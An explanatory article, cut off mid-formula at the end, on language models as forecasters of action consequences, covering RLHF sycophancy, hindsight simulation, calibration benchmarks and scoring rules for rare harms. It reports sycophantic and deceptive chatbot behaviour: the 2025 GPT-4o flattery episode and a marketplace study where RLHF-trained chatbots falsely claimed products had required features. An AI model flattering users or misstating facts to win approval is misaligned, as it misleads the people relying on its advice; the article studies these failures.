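# Overconfidence and neglect of rare severe outcomes when language models forecast the consequences of actions

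## Language models as judges of what an action will lead to

A large language model is a program that learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a situation and an action someone might take in it, the model can describe what happens next or estimate the probability of a particular result. A language model used this way is a consequence simulator. People use one informally when they ask a chatbot whether to confront a colleague or lend money to a brother. AI developers also use consequence simulators to train other models. They turn the simulator's forecast into a score that a second model learns from, so errors in the forecast end up in the second model's behavior.

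These forecasts deserve trust to the extent that their probabilities match what happens, especially for harms that are unlikely but severe. The evidence on whether models overlook such harms is mixed, since some models lean toward optimism and others toward pessimism, so each case needs testing. Interest in simulated consequences grew partly out of a weakness in how developers train chatbots.

### Why raters reward advice that sounds good

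A newly built language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, they train the model on example answers so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. Second, they ask people to compare answers to the same prompt, and use those choices to train a separate reward model that can give any new answer a single score, called the reward. Third, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to maximize the reward by making high-scoring answers more likely.

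None of these steps uses information about what happened after the conversation. Suppose someone asks whether to lend their savings to their brother. One answer calls the loan a generous gesture that will bring the two closer. Another recommends written terms and warns that the money may not be repaid. A rater compares the answers in about a minute, but the outcome of the loan won't be known for years. The rater has to guess it, relying mostly on the answers themselves. An answer that predicts a better outcome therefore makes the rater more optimistic about the loan and earns a higher rating.

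People do seem to rate flattering replies more highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single exchange with a flattering model left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they rated the flattering replies as higher in quality. The experiments measured intentions, not what happened to the relationships, but the quality ratings are worrying for training because RLHF relies on human ratings.

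OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside several other changes. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began rolling it back four days after the release started. The company concluded that the clicks had probably amplified this behavior, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Before the release, its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had mostly shown good results.

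One remedy is to ask raters to think further ahead, as *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) did with separate rankings for the advice a person would most want now and for longer-term help. The second ranking was still, in the study's words, "anticipated rather than observed". Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training should reward delayed outcomes such as reduced regret. They add that it rarely does because someone has to follow up with users, and the resulting feedback is sparse and hard to turn into a training signal.

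### Hindsight simulation

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to avoid the wait. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has a language model simulate what the advice leads to and only then asks for the rating. One round in their shopping setting runs as follows.

1. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, as cheaply as possible, questions a shop's chatbot. The chatbot has the full list of features for three sets. The customer does not.
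2. A language model playing the customer reasons in writing about the conversation and then chooses one of the three sets or no purchase.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts how the surroundings change after an action, supplies the outcome: the set has 8K resolution, or it lacks it.
4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the outcome compares the service with that of a second shop and picks the better one. In the main experiments this evaluator was also a language model.
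5. The chatbot trains on these preferences, either through a reward model, with an algorithm called PPO, or directly on the pairs, with one called DPO.

Ordinary RLHF, in this comparison, collects the preference without step 3.

Besides the marketplace, the researchers built settings for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting has ten categories of goods. A scenario offers three options from one category, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot's information may list a feature as present, absent or unspecified. The researchers collected 11,000 preference comparisons for each setting, and they kept a further 1,200 scenarios for testing.

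They scored the customer's actual benefit separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature has a utility of −1. The utility of a suitable purchase is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first has a utility of 1 and buying the second has a utility of about 0.77.

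Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility. When a small model, Llama-2-7b, was trained with PPO on immediate feedback, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average true utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that did not meet their requirement. Training the same model with hindsight produced a utility of +0.18 and a satisfaction of 0.41. This is a large improvement, but still far below the utility of 1 that a customer earns by buying the cheapest suitable item. Immediate ratings had the same effects in the restaurant and course settings, and hindsight raised utility there too.

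*Machine Bullshit*, a companion paper by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), counted the chatbots' claims in the same marketplace, which helps explain how they earned such ratings. When Llama-3-8b's information did not specify whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, the model claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When the information listed the feature as absent, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. A model's statement about a consequence can therefore diverge from the probability implied by its own outputs.

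Human shoppers reacted much as the simulated ones had. Liang and colleagues gave each of 200 people a shopping scenario with one of two chatbots, and collected ratings before and after revealing whether the purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
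|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome was known, people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. The researchers also compared their artificial evaluator with people in ten scenarios with 30 participants each. It preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the agreement is reassuring for choices this simple.

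The theoretical case for the method depends on whose beliefs determine the rating. Liang and colleagues define a foresight value, the benefit that a person expects given their own beliefs after the conversation, and a hindsight value, the benefit expected under the world model's beliefs. The chatbot can change the foresight value by what it says, but not the hindsight value, provided that the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model may be wrong, but its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. Consistent with this, utility under PPO was still positive (+0.12) when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

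The experiments provide only limited evidence about forecasting. The "future" in the marketplace is a fact already recorded in a table, and nothing in it is rare or catastrophic. Reporting whether a television has 8K resolution, as the world model must do, is much easier than estimating the chance that a loan ends in a lawsuit. The argument also deals only with removing the chatbot's influence on the forecast, and leaves open whether the forecast includes the harm at all.

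### Predicted outcomes as the reward

In hindsight simulation, an evaluator judges the simulated outcome, and the reward comes from that judgment. Several newer systems take the reward more directly from the prediction, mostly for software agents, which are models that act in a computer environment over many steps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines the predictor in general terms as a language world model, which generates the environment's response from the interaction history and the agent's latest action.

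One attraction of using a model is that it can predict the results of actions that were not taken, which can't be observed. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses a world model for this purpose. Its agents play text games in which the only reward is a 1 for finishing the task within 40 steps. A second model, the critic, estimates the probability of eventual success from any position, and the value of a step is the change it makes in that probability. For steps the agent did not take, the world model predicts the position that would have followed.

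Cost is another attraction. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, train agents that write machine-learning experiments. Running every experiment is slow, so a language model predicts the result and the prediction serves as the reward, which makes training three to four times faster. They write the predicted score as the sum of three parts:

predicted score = true score + bias + noise

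Random noise averages out over many predictions, but bias remains. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on final performance in which the bias term does not shrink with longer training. To limit the bias, they actually run about 10% of the groups of experiments and use the results to correct the predictions for the rest.

Other papers also base the predictor on real results. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the researchers give the world model records of past experiments and keep adding the real outcomes of a few proposals that it rated highly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) trains a model on programs that have actually run to predict only the reward, without describing the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (2026) explains that a model acting as judge reexamines the information the predictor already had, so its biases can pass into the reward, whereas an event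 that has since happened adds new information.

Code finishes running in minutes or hours, but advice about loans, marriages and medicines takes much longer to show results. A harm that occurs in one case in 500 will also usually be missing from a handful of checks against real outcomes. In those domains, judgments about an action have to rely more on the simulator's own probabilities.

### Probabilities and how to check them

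A probability forecast gives a definite event a probability between 0 and 1, such as an 85% chance that the brother repays the loan by the end of 2028. One outcome cannot show that the probability was wrong, since events with a probability of 85% fail to happen 15% of the time, so checking requires many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 10% happen about 10% of the time. A reliability table groups forecasts by stated probability and shows how many of the events in each group happened. The table below uses invented figures for two forecasters, each with 1,000 forecasts at every probability level.

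| Stated probability | Events that happened: calibrated forecaster | Events that happened: overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 180 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 90% | 900 | 820 |
| 99% | 990 | 950 |

The second forecaster is overconfident, meaning that its stated probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the actual frequencies are. Events it gives a 1% chance happen 5% of the time, whether they are disasters or windfalls. Optimism differs in that the error depends on whether the outcome is welcome. An optimist rates good outcomes as more likely, or bad ones as less likely, than is consistent or accurate. The two faults can have opposite effects on an estimate. If a catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, an overconfident forecaster might say 99%, while an optimistic one would give a figure below 90%.

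Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also gives credit for telling the days apart. For one forecast it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A set of forecasts receives the average, and lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If the true probability is q, the score comes out on average at (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so stating one's true belief is the best policy. A score with that property is a proper scoring rule.

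Choosing between actions requires values as well as probabilities. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result. A consequence simulator can help estimate it by stating a probability for each result, or by generating rollouts (single simulated courses of events) whose values the user then averages.

### A small gain and a rare large loss

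Consider two actions. Action A gains 1 unit nearly every time, but with probability 0.2%, or one time in 500, it loses 1,000 units instead. Action B gains 0.5 for certain. A could be skipping a safety inspection to save an afternoon, and B having the inspection done and saving less time. The true expected value of A is

0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × (−1,000) = −1.002

so B is the better choice by about 1.5 units. What a simulator recommends depends on the probability it gives the loss.

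| Probability given to the loss | Estimated value of A | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (ten times too high) | −19.02 | B |
| 0.2% (correct) | −1.002 | B |
| about 0.05% | +0.50 | tie |
| 0.02% (ten times too low) | about +0.80 | A |
| 0 (loss missing) | +1.00 | A |

The preferred action changes when 1 − 1,001p equals 0.5, which happens at a probability p of about 0.05%. A simulator can therefore understate the probability of the loss by a factor of almost four and still lead to the right choice. Understating it by a factor of ten leads to the wrong choice, although the stated probability is off by less than a fifth of a percentage point. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the simulator's estimate for A then has a bias of about +1.80.

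Overstating the loss does no harm here only because B was the better action anyway. If the true probability were 0.02%, a simulator's estimate of 0.2% would steer people away from the better action and leave them about 0.3 units worse off on average each time.

The last two rows of the table lead to the same choice through different faults. In the row for 0.02%, the simulator lists the loss but gives it too low a probability, which is underestimation. In the bottom row, the fault is omission: the loss never appears, so it is treated as impossible. If a simulator consistently understates rare losses tenfold, someone who learns this can multiply its probabilities by ten or give heavy losses extra weight, but neither correction changes a probability of zero. Omission is also harder to notice, because the forecast contains no figure to dispute and the reader must already know that the loss could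 happen. Advice can omit risks in the same way. *Machine Bullshit* gives the example of a remark that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks, where every word may be true.

Rollouts can omit a rare loss even when the simulator assigns it exactly the right probability. If a user draws 100 rollouts of A, about 82% of the time none of them will contain the loss, and A will appear to be worth +1. Otherwise, at least one will contain it, and the average will be about −9 or lower. No batch of 100 gives an average near the true value of −1.002. A rater who sees just one rollout of each action will judge A better 998 times in 1,000.

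## How well stated probabilities match what happens

A reliability table shows calibration in detail, but researchers who compare many models usually want a single number. The standard one is the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of ten percentage points each. For each bin they take the gap between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened, ignoring its sign. The error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it:

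expected calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |f − p|

In each bin, n is the number of forecasts, p is their average stated probability and f is the fraction of the forecast events that happened. N is the total number of forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0. The overconfident forecaster in the earlier invented table made equally many forecasts at each level, with gaps of 4, 8, 0, 8 and 4 percentage points, so its error is the average gap of 4.8 points, or 0.048.

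The formula drops the sign of each gap, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from its opposite, hedging, which means stating probabilities too close to 50%. The next table compares the same overconfident forecaster with an invented one that hedges.

| Overconfident: stated | Overconfident: happened | Hedging: stated | Hedging: happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 18% | 18% | 10% |
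| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The overconfident and hedging forecasters both have an expected calibration error of 0.048, but in their lowest forecasts, the overconfident one understates the chance of a rare disaster fivefold and the hedging one overstates it fivefold. A test of whether a model underrates unlikely harms therefore has to examine its lowest forecasts separately.

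Some studies ask for the probability that an event will happen, while others ask for an answer and then for the forecaster's confidence that it is right. Someone who answers "no" with 90% confidence has given the event a probability of 10%, and a researcher who records it as 90% will score a good forecast as a very bad one.

### Language models against expert forecasters

By 2026, AI forecasting systems were roughly as accurate overall as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest that compares these systems with superforecasters, people with some of the most accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where the price or the crowd's forecast serves as a probability. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have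 likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the results are consistent with equal accuracy. On market questions, it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

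The institute noted that it had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. *Not So Fast* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, pointed out that people had made their forecasts in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating, although teams of superforecasters do better than individuals. Good Judgment also suspected that the models were relying on market prices, which ForecastBench supplies with the market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

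Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much seeing market prices improves scores on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The institute's baseline models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the supplied price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so supplying prices does not by itself give the models an advantage over them.

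The prices matter more for what the results imply about advice, because no market quotes a price on whether a particular brother will repay a loan. Without prices, the baseline models did little better than a constant 50%. Search can make up for part of that. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system that looks for news on its own, using 76 market questions from ForecastBench. Its Brier score improved from 0.116 with neither search nor prices to 0.103 with prices alone, 0.085 with search alone, and 0.075 with both. But such news reports rarely exist for a private decision.

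Metaculus, a forecasting platform, collects fresh human forecasts for its own contest, FutureEval. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −1.25 corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals gave it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20.03, which corresponds to about 18% lower. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

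*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, noted that the professional team had won every comparison up to then. By November, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat top human performance on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. Most of these AI forecasters are specialized systems built around search. Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind them.

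These contests rank forecasters by average accuracy, and errors on rare events barely change that average. A system can therefore match the superforecasters even if its lowest probabilities are several times too low.

### What happened to events given about 5%

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) contains one of the few published breakdowns of low forecasts. Its test, KalshiBench, uses 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. All the questions closed in October or November 2025, after the five tested models' training data ended, and 40% resolved "yes". The models received each question and the rules for settling it.

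Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events probabilities below 10%, averaging 5.4%. If those probabilities were well calibrated, about two of the events would be expected to happen, but seven did (19%). With so few forecasts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 35%, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the events were independent and each had a 5.4% chance, seven or more would happen only about three times in 1,000.

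The other models' lowest forecasts were also too low, apart from GPT-5.2's, of which there was only one.

| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average stated probability | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 7 (19%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 2 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3.0% | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 10 (26%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 26 (36%) |

An error of this size could change a decision, since someone who would accept a 5% risk of losing their savings might well refuse a 19% risk. But the questions were mostly about sports, politics and entertainment, so these results are weak evidence about forecasts of harm. Claude's high forecasts were also too high. Of 20 events to which it gave an average probability of 95%, 14 happened. Errors at both ends suggest general overconfidence and are not evidence that the model underestimated bad outcomes in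 particular.

### What GPT-5.2's numbers meant

The main comparison in KalshiBench is less reliable. Nel reports an expected calibration error of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2, the worst of the five models. The paper's other tables suggest that much of this difference comes from a misunderstanding of what the numbers meant.

The model had to answer "yes" or "no", then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". The prompt ended with an instruction to be calibrated and an explanation that a forecaster who is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time. That explanation describes confidence in the chosen answer, whether it is "yes" or "no".

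GPT-5.2 gave only one number below 50, yet it answered "no" 231 times. If its numbers were the probabilities of "yes", it should have answered "yes" to 299 of the 300 questions. Those answers would have been right about 41% of the time, since most questions resolved "no". Its actual answers were right 65% of the time.

A second pair of figures supports the same conclusion. When GPT-5.2 stated confidence above 90%, its answers were wrong 27.7% of the time, yet only 33.7% of the events in the top bin of its reliability table happened. Both figures can be correct only if many of its high confidence values were for the answer "no".

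The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 was reporting its confidence in the answer it chose. This is an inference from the published totals, and only the individual responses could confirm it. If so, the scoring treated confident, correct "no" answers as confident, wrong forecasts of "yes", which would inflate the calibration error.

Nel's tables also give each model's average confidence in its answers, counting a 5% forecast as 95% confidence in "no". This average is the same on either reading, so it can be compared with the share of correct answers. The last column below shows the average minus that share.

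| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |

The last column is a lower limit on the answers' calibration error, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. All five models are still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out from the others. Part of Claude's lead in the original ranking may come from following the instruction about the number more closely.

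Nel also concluded, mainly from GPT-5.2's score, that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The three models that the paper describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning still have the largest gaps, but they differ from the other two in many other ways. Metaculus made a cleaner comparison by running eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. The score measures overall forecasting skill, so calibration could still have suffered, but the result makes it less likely that reasoning harms calibration in general.

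Claude's result for the lowest bin still holds. A model is very unlikely to choose an answer and then give 5% as its confidence in that answer, so numbers that low are almost certainly probabilities of the event.

The same ambiguity affects *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026), which compared calibration by topic on 150 questions. Karkar and Chopra asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and scored the confidence as the probability of "yes". In their examples, one "no" comes with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85. Some of their scores would be impossible if every confidence had been the probability of "yes" and had matched the answer given. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of 25 geopolitical questions correctly, with a Brier score of 0.40. If its confidence had been at least 0.5 for every "yes" and at most 0.5 for every "no", each correct answer would have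 added at most 0.25 to the total and each of the three wrong ones at most 1, for an average of no more than 0.34.

The paper's examples of news misleading a model do not depend on how forecasts are scored. A model without news correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, citing precedent and political obstacles. It switched its answer when given headlines that called the increase likely. A consequence simulator that reads about one vivid possibility might overestimate its probability in the same way.

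### Better calibration in Prophet Arena

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) also took their questions from Kalshi but found much smaller errors. In their benchmark, Prophet Arena, a search program collects news about an event, and every model receives the same summary and the current market prices. The models then give a probability for each possible outcome. They don't also choose an answer, so each number can refer only to the probability of that outcome.

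The study covers 23 models and 1,367 events. Of the five models it features, the three with the best Brier scores (GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4) had expected calibration errors between 0.041 and 0.043. Market prices had an error of 0.069, and weaker models ranged from 0.06 to 0.2. The best-calibrated model of all, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%.

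This is good evidence that strong models can be well calibrated at low probabilities when they have relevant information. However, the models could see the prices, so it is hard to say how much of the calibration was due to the models themselves. The mix of questions probably helped too. About 76% of the events were in sports, and the 1,367 events contained 72,136 separate yes-or-no propositions, or about 53 each. For an event such as which of 30 basketball teams will win a championship, 29 propositions resolve "no", and a forecaster can safely give most of the teams a very low probability. This is easier than judging the chance that a particular loan will end in a lawsuit.

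### Hedging, and the cost of correcting it

Alur and colleagues report the opposite fault from Nel, which is that language models hedge. They say a model may give 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%, and 95% to a certain event on the grounds that unexpected things can happen. They suspect RLHF is responsible. Their system, the AIA Forecaster, corrects for this after making its forecast.

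The system runs ten independent searches and forecasts for each question. A supervising model looks for disagreements among them and searches again to settle them. The last step is Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability through its odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. The AIA Forecaster multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, or about 1.73:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × ln(p / (1 − p))

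Here p is the original probability and p′ is the corrected one. The correction leaves 50% unchanged, moves lower probabilities toward 0%, and moves higher ones toward 100%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, it improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. The correction changes small probabilities by a far larger proportion.

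| Before correction | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.3% | 2.4 times |
| 5% | 0.6% | 8 times |
| 1% | 0.035% | 29 times |
| 0.2% | 0.002% | 94 times |

The last row is the probability of the large loss in the earlier example of actions A and B. Even if a simulator started with the correct probability, this correction would lower it far below 0.05%, the point at which the preferred action changes. Alur and colleagues designed the correction for news and market questions, and it works well for them. Applying it to forecasts of rare harms would be dangerous without separate evidence that those forecasts are too high. In KalshiBench, the events that Claude Opus 4.5 put at 5.4% happened 19% of the time, and the correction would have lowered that forecast to 0.7%.

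The hedging may also come partly from combining forecasts. If one run gives 1% and another gives 19%, the average is 10%, which is less extreme than the more confident run. Consistent with this, Alur and colleagues found that the superforecasters' median forecasts improved most with a multiplier of 1.72, almost the same as the one they used for their own system. Since pooled human forecasts also needed about this much correction, needing it does not show that a model's individual forecasts are hedged. A simulator's single answer and an average of ten answers may need adjusting in opposite directions.

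### Corrections learned from past results

Researchers can learn a correction from questions that have already resolved instead of fixing the multiplier in advance. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested two standard methods. One was a version of Platt scaling with parameters fitted to past outcomes. The other, isotonic regression, replaces each stated probability with a level estimated from past outcomes, without ever moving a higher forecast below a lower one. Neither method can reverse the order of two forecasts, so if a model rates a dangerous action as safer than a harmless one, the correction can't put them in the right order.

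Dai and colleagues fitted the corrections on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, another prediction market. They tested the corrections first on later questions from the same two platforms, then on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The figures below are expected calibration errors for Qwen3-32B.

| Method | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
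| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Calibrator that reads the question | 0.046 | 0.059 |

Both standard methods improved calibration on familiar sources but worsened it on Kalshi. The last row shows Dai and colleagues' own method, which uses a small language model that takes the question and the original forecast as input and is trained on both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. This method stayed much better calibrated on Kalshi, perhaps because it can treat different kinds of question differently.

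The failure on Kalshi suggests that corrections may also fail for consequence simulators. The outcomes available for fitting a correction come mostly from public events that resolve within months, and private advice differs from those questions much more than Kalshi's questions differ from Polymarket's. Any method of this kind also needs resolved examples of the events whose probabilities it corrects, and these are seldom available for rare harms.

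### Reading confidence from inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, may also contain better information about its reliability than its written answers do. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the model's answer to a forecasting question would turn out to be right. They did not change the model itself.

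Eternis-Forecaster 8B was overconfident when it stated its confidence. Answers it gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those it gave with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. The expected calibration error was 0.093 for its stated confidence and 0.044 for a probe's estimates. On GLM-4.7-Flash, a general-purpose model without special training in forecasting, the probe reduced the error from 0.287 to 0.054. The probe's advantage on Eternis-Forecaster was smaller for unfamiliar material. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the error was 0.178 for the model's stated confidence and 0.140 for the probe.

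A developer who uses a model's forecasts as a reward could discount the less reliable ones with such a probe. But the probe estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct, not the probability of any other particular outcome. If a model predicts that a loan will be repaid and the probe gives that answer a 70% chance of being right, the remaining 30% covers everything from a late payment to a lawsuit, and the probe cannot estimate how likely each of those is.

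In another experiment from the paper, the researchers made a larger model in the same family answer immediately, without reasoning first, and examined the probabilities it gave to different possible answers. When the immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from the candidates. Reasoning fixed only 4% of these errors, and in 72% of them it made the model more committed to the same wrong answer. The questions were about news events, but a simulator that begins with an incomplete list of consequences could fail in the same way.

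### Forecasts that depend on an action

Nearly all of this evidence concerns unconditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of whether something will happen by a certain date. A consequence simulator has to make conditional forecasts, predicting what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Alur and colleagues state that their system covers only unconditional yes-or-no events and that conditional forecasts would need significant further work.

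According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the conditional questions. Models have improved since then. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected progress on conditional questions to be gradual. They thought models were still behind the best superforecasters and would not guess whether models were better or worse than an average smart person. The institute was preparing a new benchmark, with results expected in a few months.

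Conditional questions are also harder to score, because a forecast about an action can be checked only if someone chooses to take it. The scored forecasts may therefore leave out the most reckless actions.

Even perfect calibration on conditional questions would not be enough to choose between actions. Suppose 200 people each have a brother who wants a loan. Half of the brothers are deep in debt, and their families fall out 50% of the time. The other families fall out 10% of the time. The loan doesn't change either rate. Brothers in deep debt press harder, so more of them get the money, and families that lend fall out more often than families that don't, even though lending has no effect.

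| | Lent the money | Fell out | Did not lend | Fell out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother deep in debt | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Brother not deep in debt | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All families | 100 | 42 | 100 | 18 |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who knows only whether the money was lent will give a 42% chance of a falling-out after a loan and an 18% chance without one. The loan has no effect on the risk in this example, but anyone relying on those figures would conclude that lending more than doubles it. Giving advice requires a causal forecast, which estimates what the action itself changes. Forecasts that aren't causal can also understate a risk. If mostly cautious people take a risky action, it will look safer than it would be for everyone else.

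Alexander describes a way to approximate causal forecasts by asking a model for many conditional forecasts, each specifying more of the background. In the loan example, asking separately about brothers who are deep in debt and brothers who are not gives the right answer. At least one company does something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, to measure how much accuracy models lose, at least inside a game, as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on repeatedly, so they can observe both what follows the decision and what would have followed without it.

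## Why accuracy scores barely register errors on rare outcomes

The usual accuracy scores work well for forecasts of 30% or 70%. But when a harm has a probability of 0.2%, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten hardly changes the score, and in a test of ordinary size the worse forecaster can easily get the better score.

### What a tenfold error costs

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show how a rule can fail to reward honesty. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who states 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who states 5% scores 0.80. Stating 0% would score 0.83, so this rule rewards forecasters for treating unlikely events as impossible.

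The formula given earlier for the average Brier score, with p as the stated probability and q as the true one, takes two lines to prove:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term, (p − q)², is the cost of stating p instead of q.

In the earlier example, action A gains 1 unit but has a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000, and action B gains 0.5 for certain. A simulator that puts the chance of that loss at 0.02% recommends A, which leaves the user about 1.5 units worse off on average than B. The error worsens the simulator's expected Brier score by 0.0018², or about 0.000003. The correction that Alur and colleagues applied to their forecasts improved the average Brier score by 0.0064, about 2,000 times as much.

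The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by −ln(the probability given to what happened), so lower is better. Subtracting the average penalty for stating q from the average penalty for stating p gives the cost of the error:

q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

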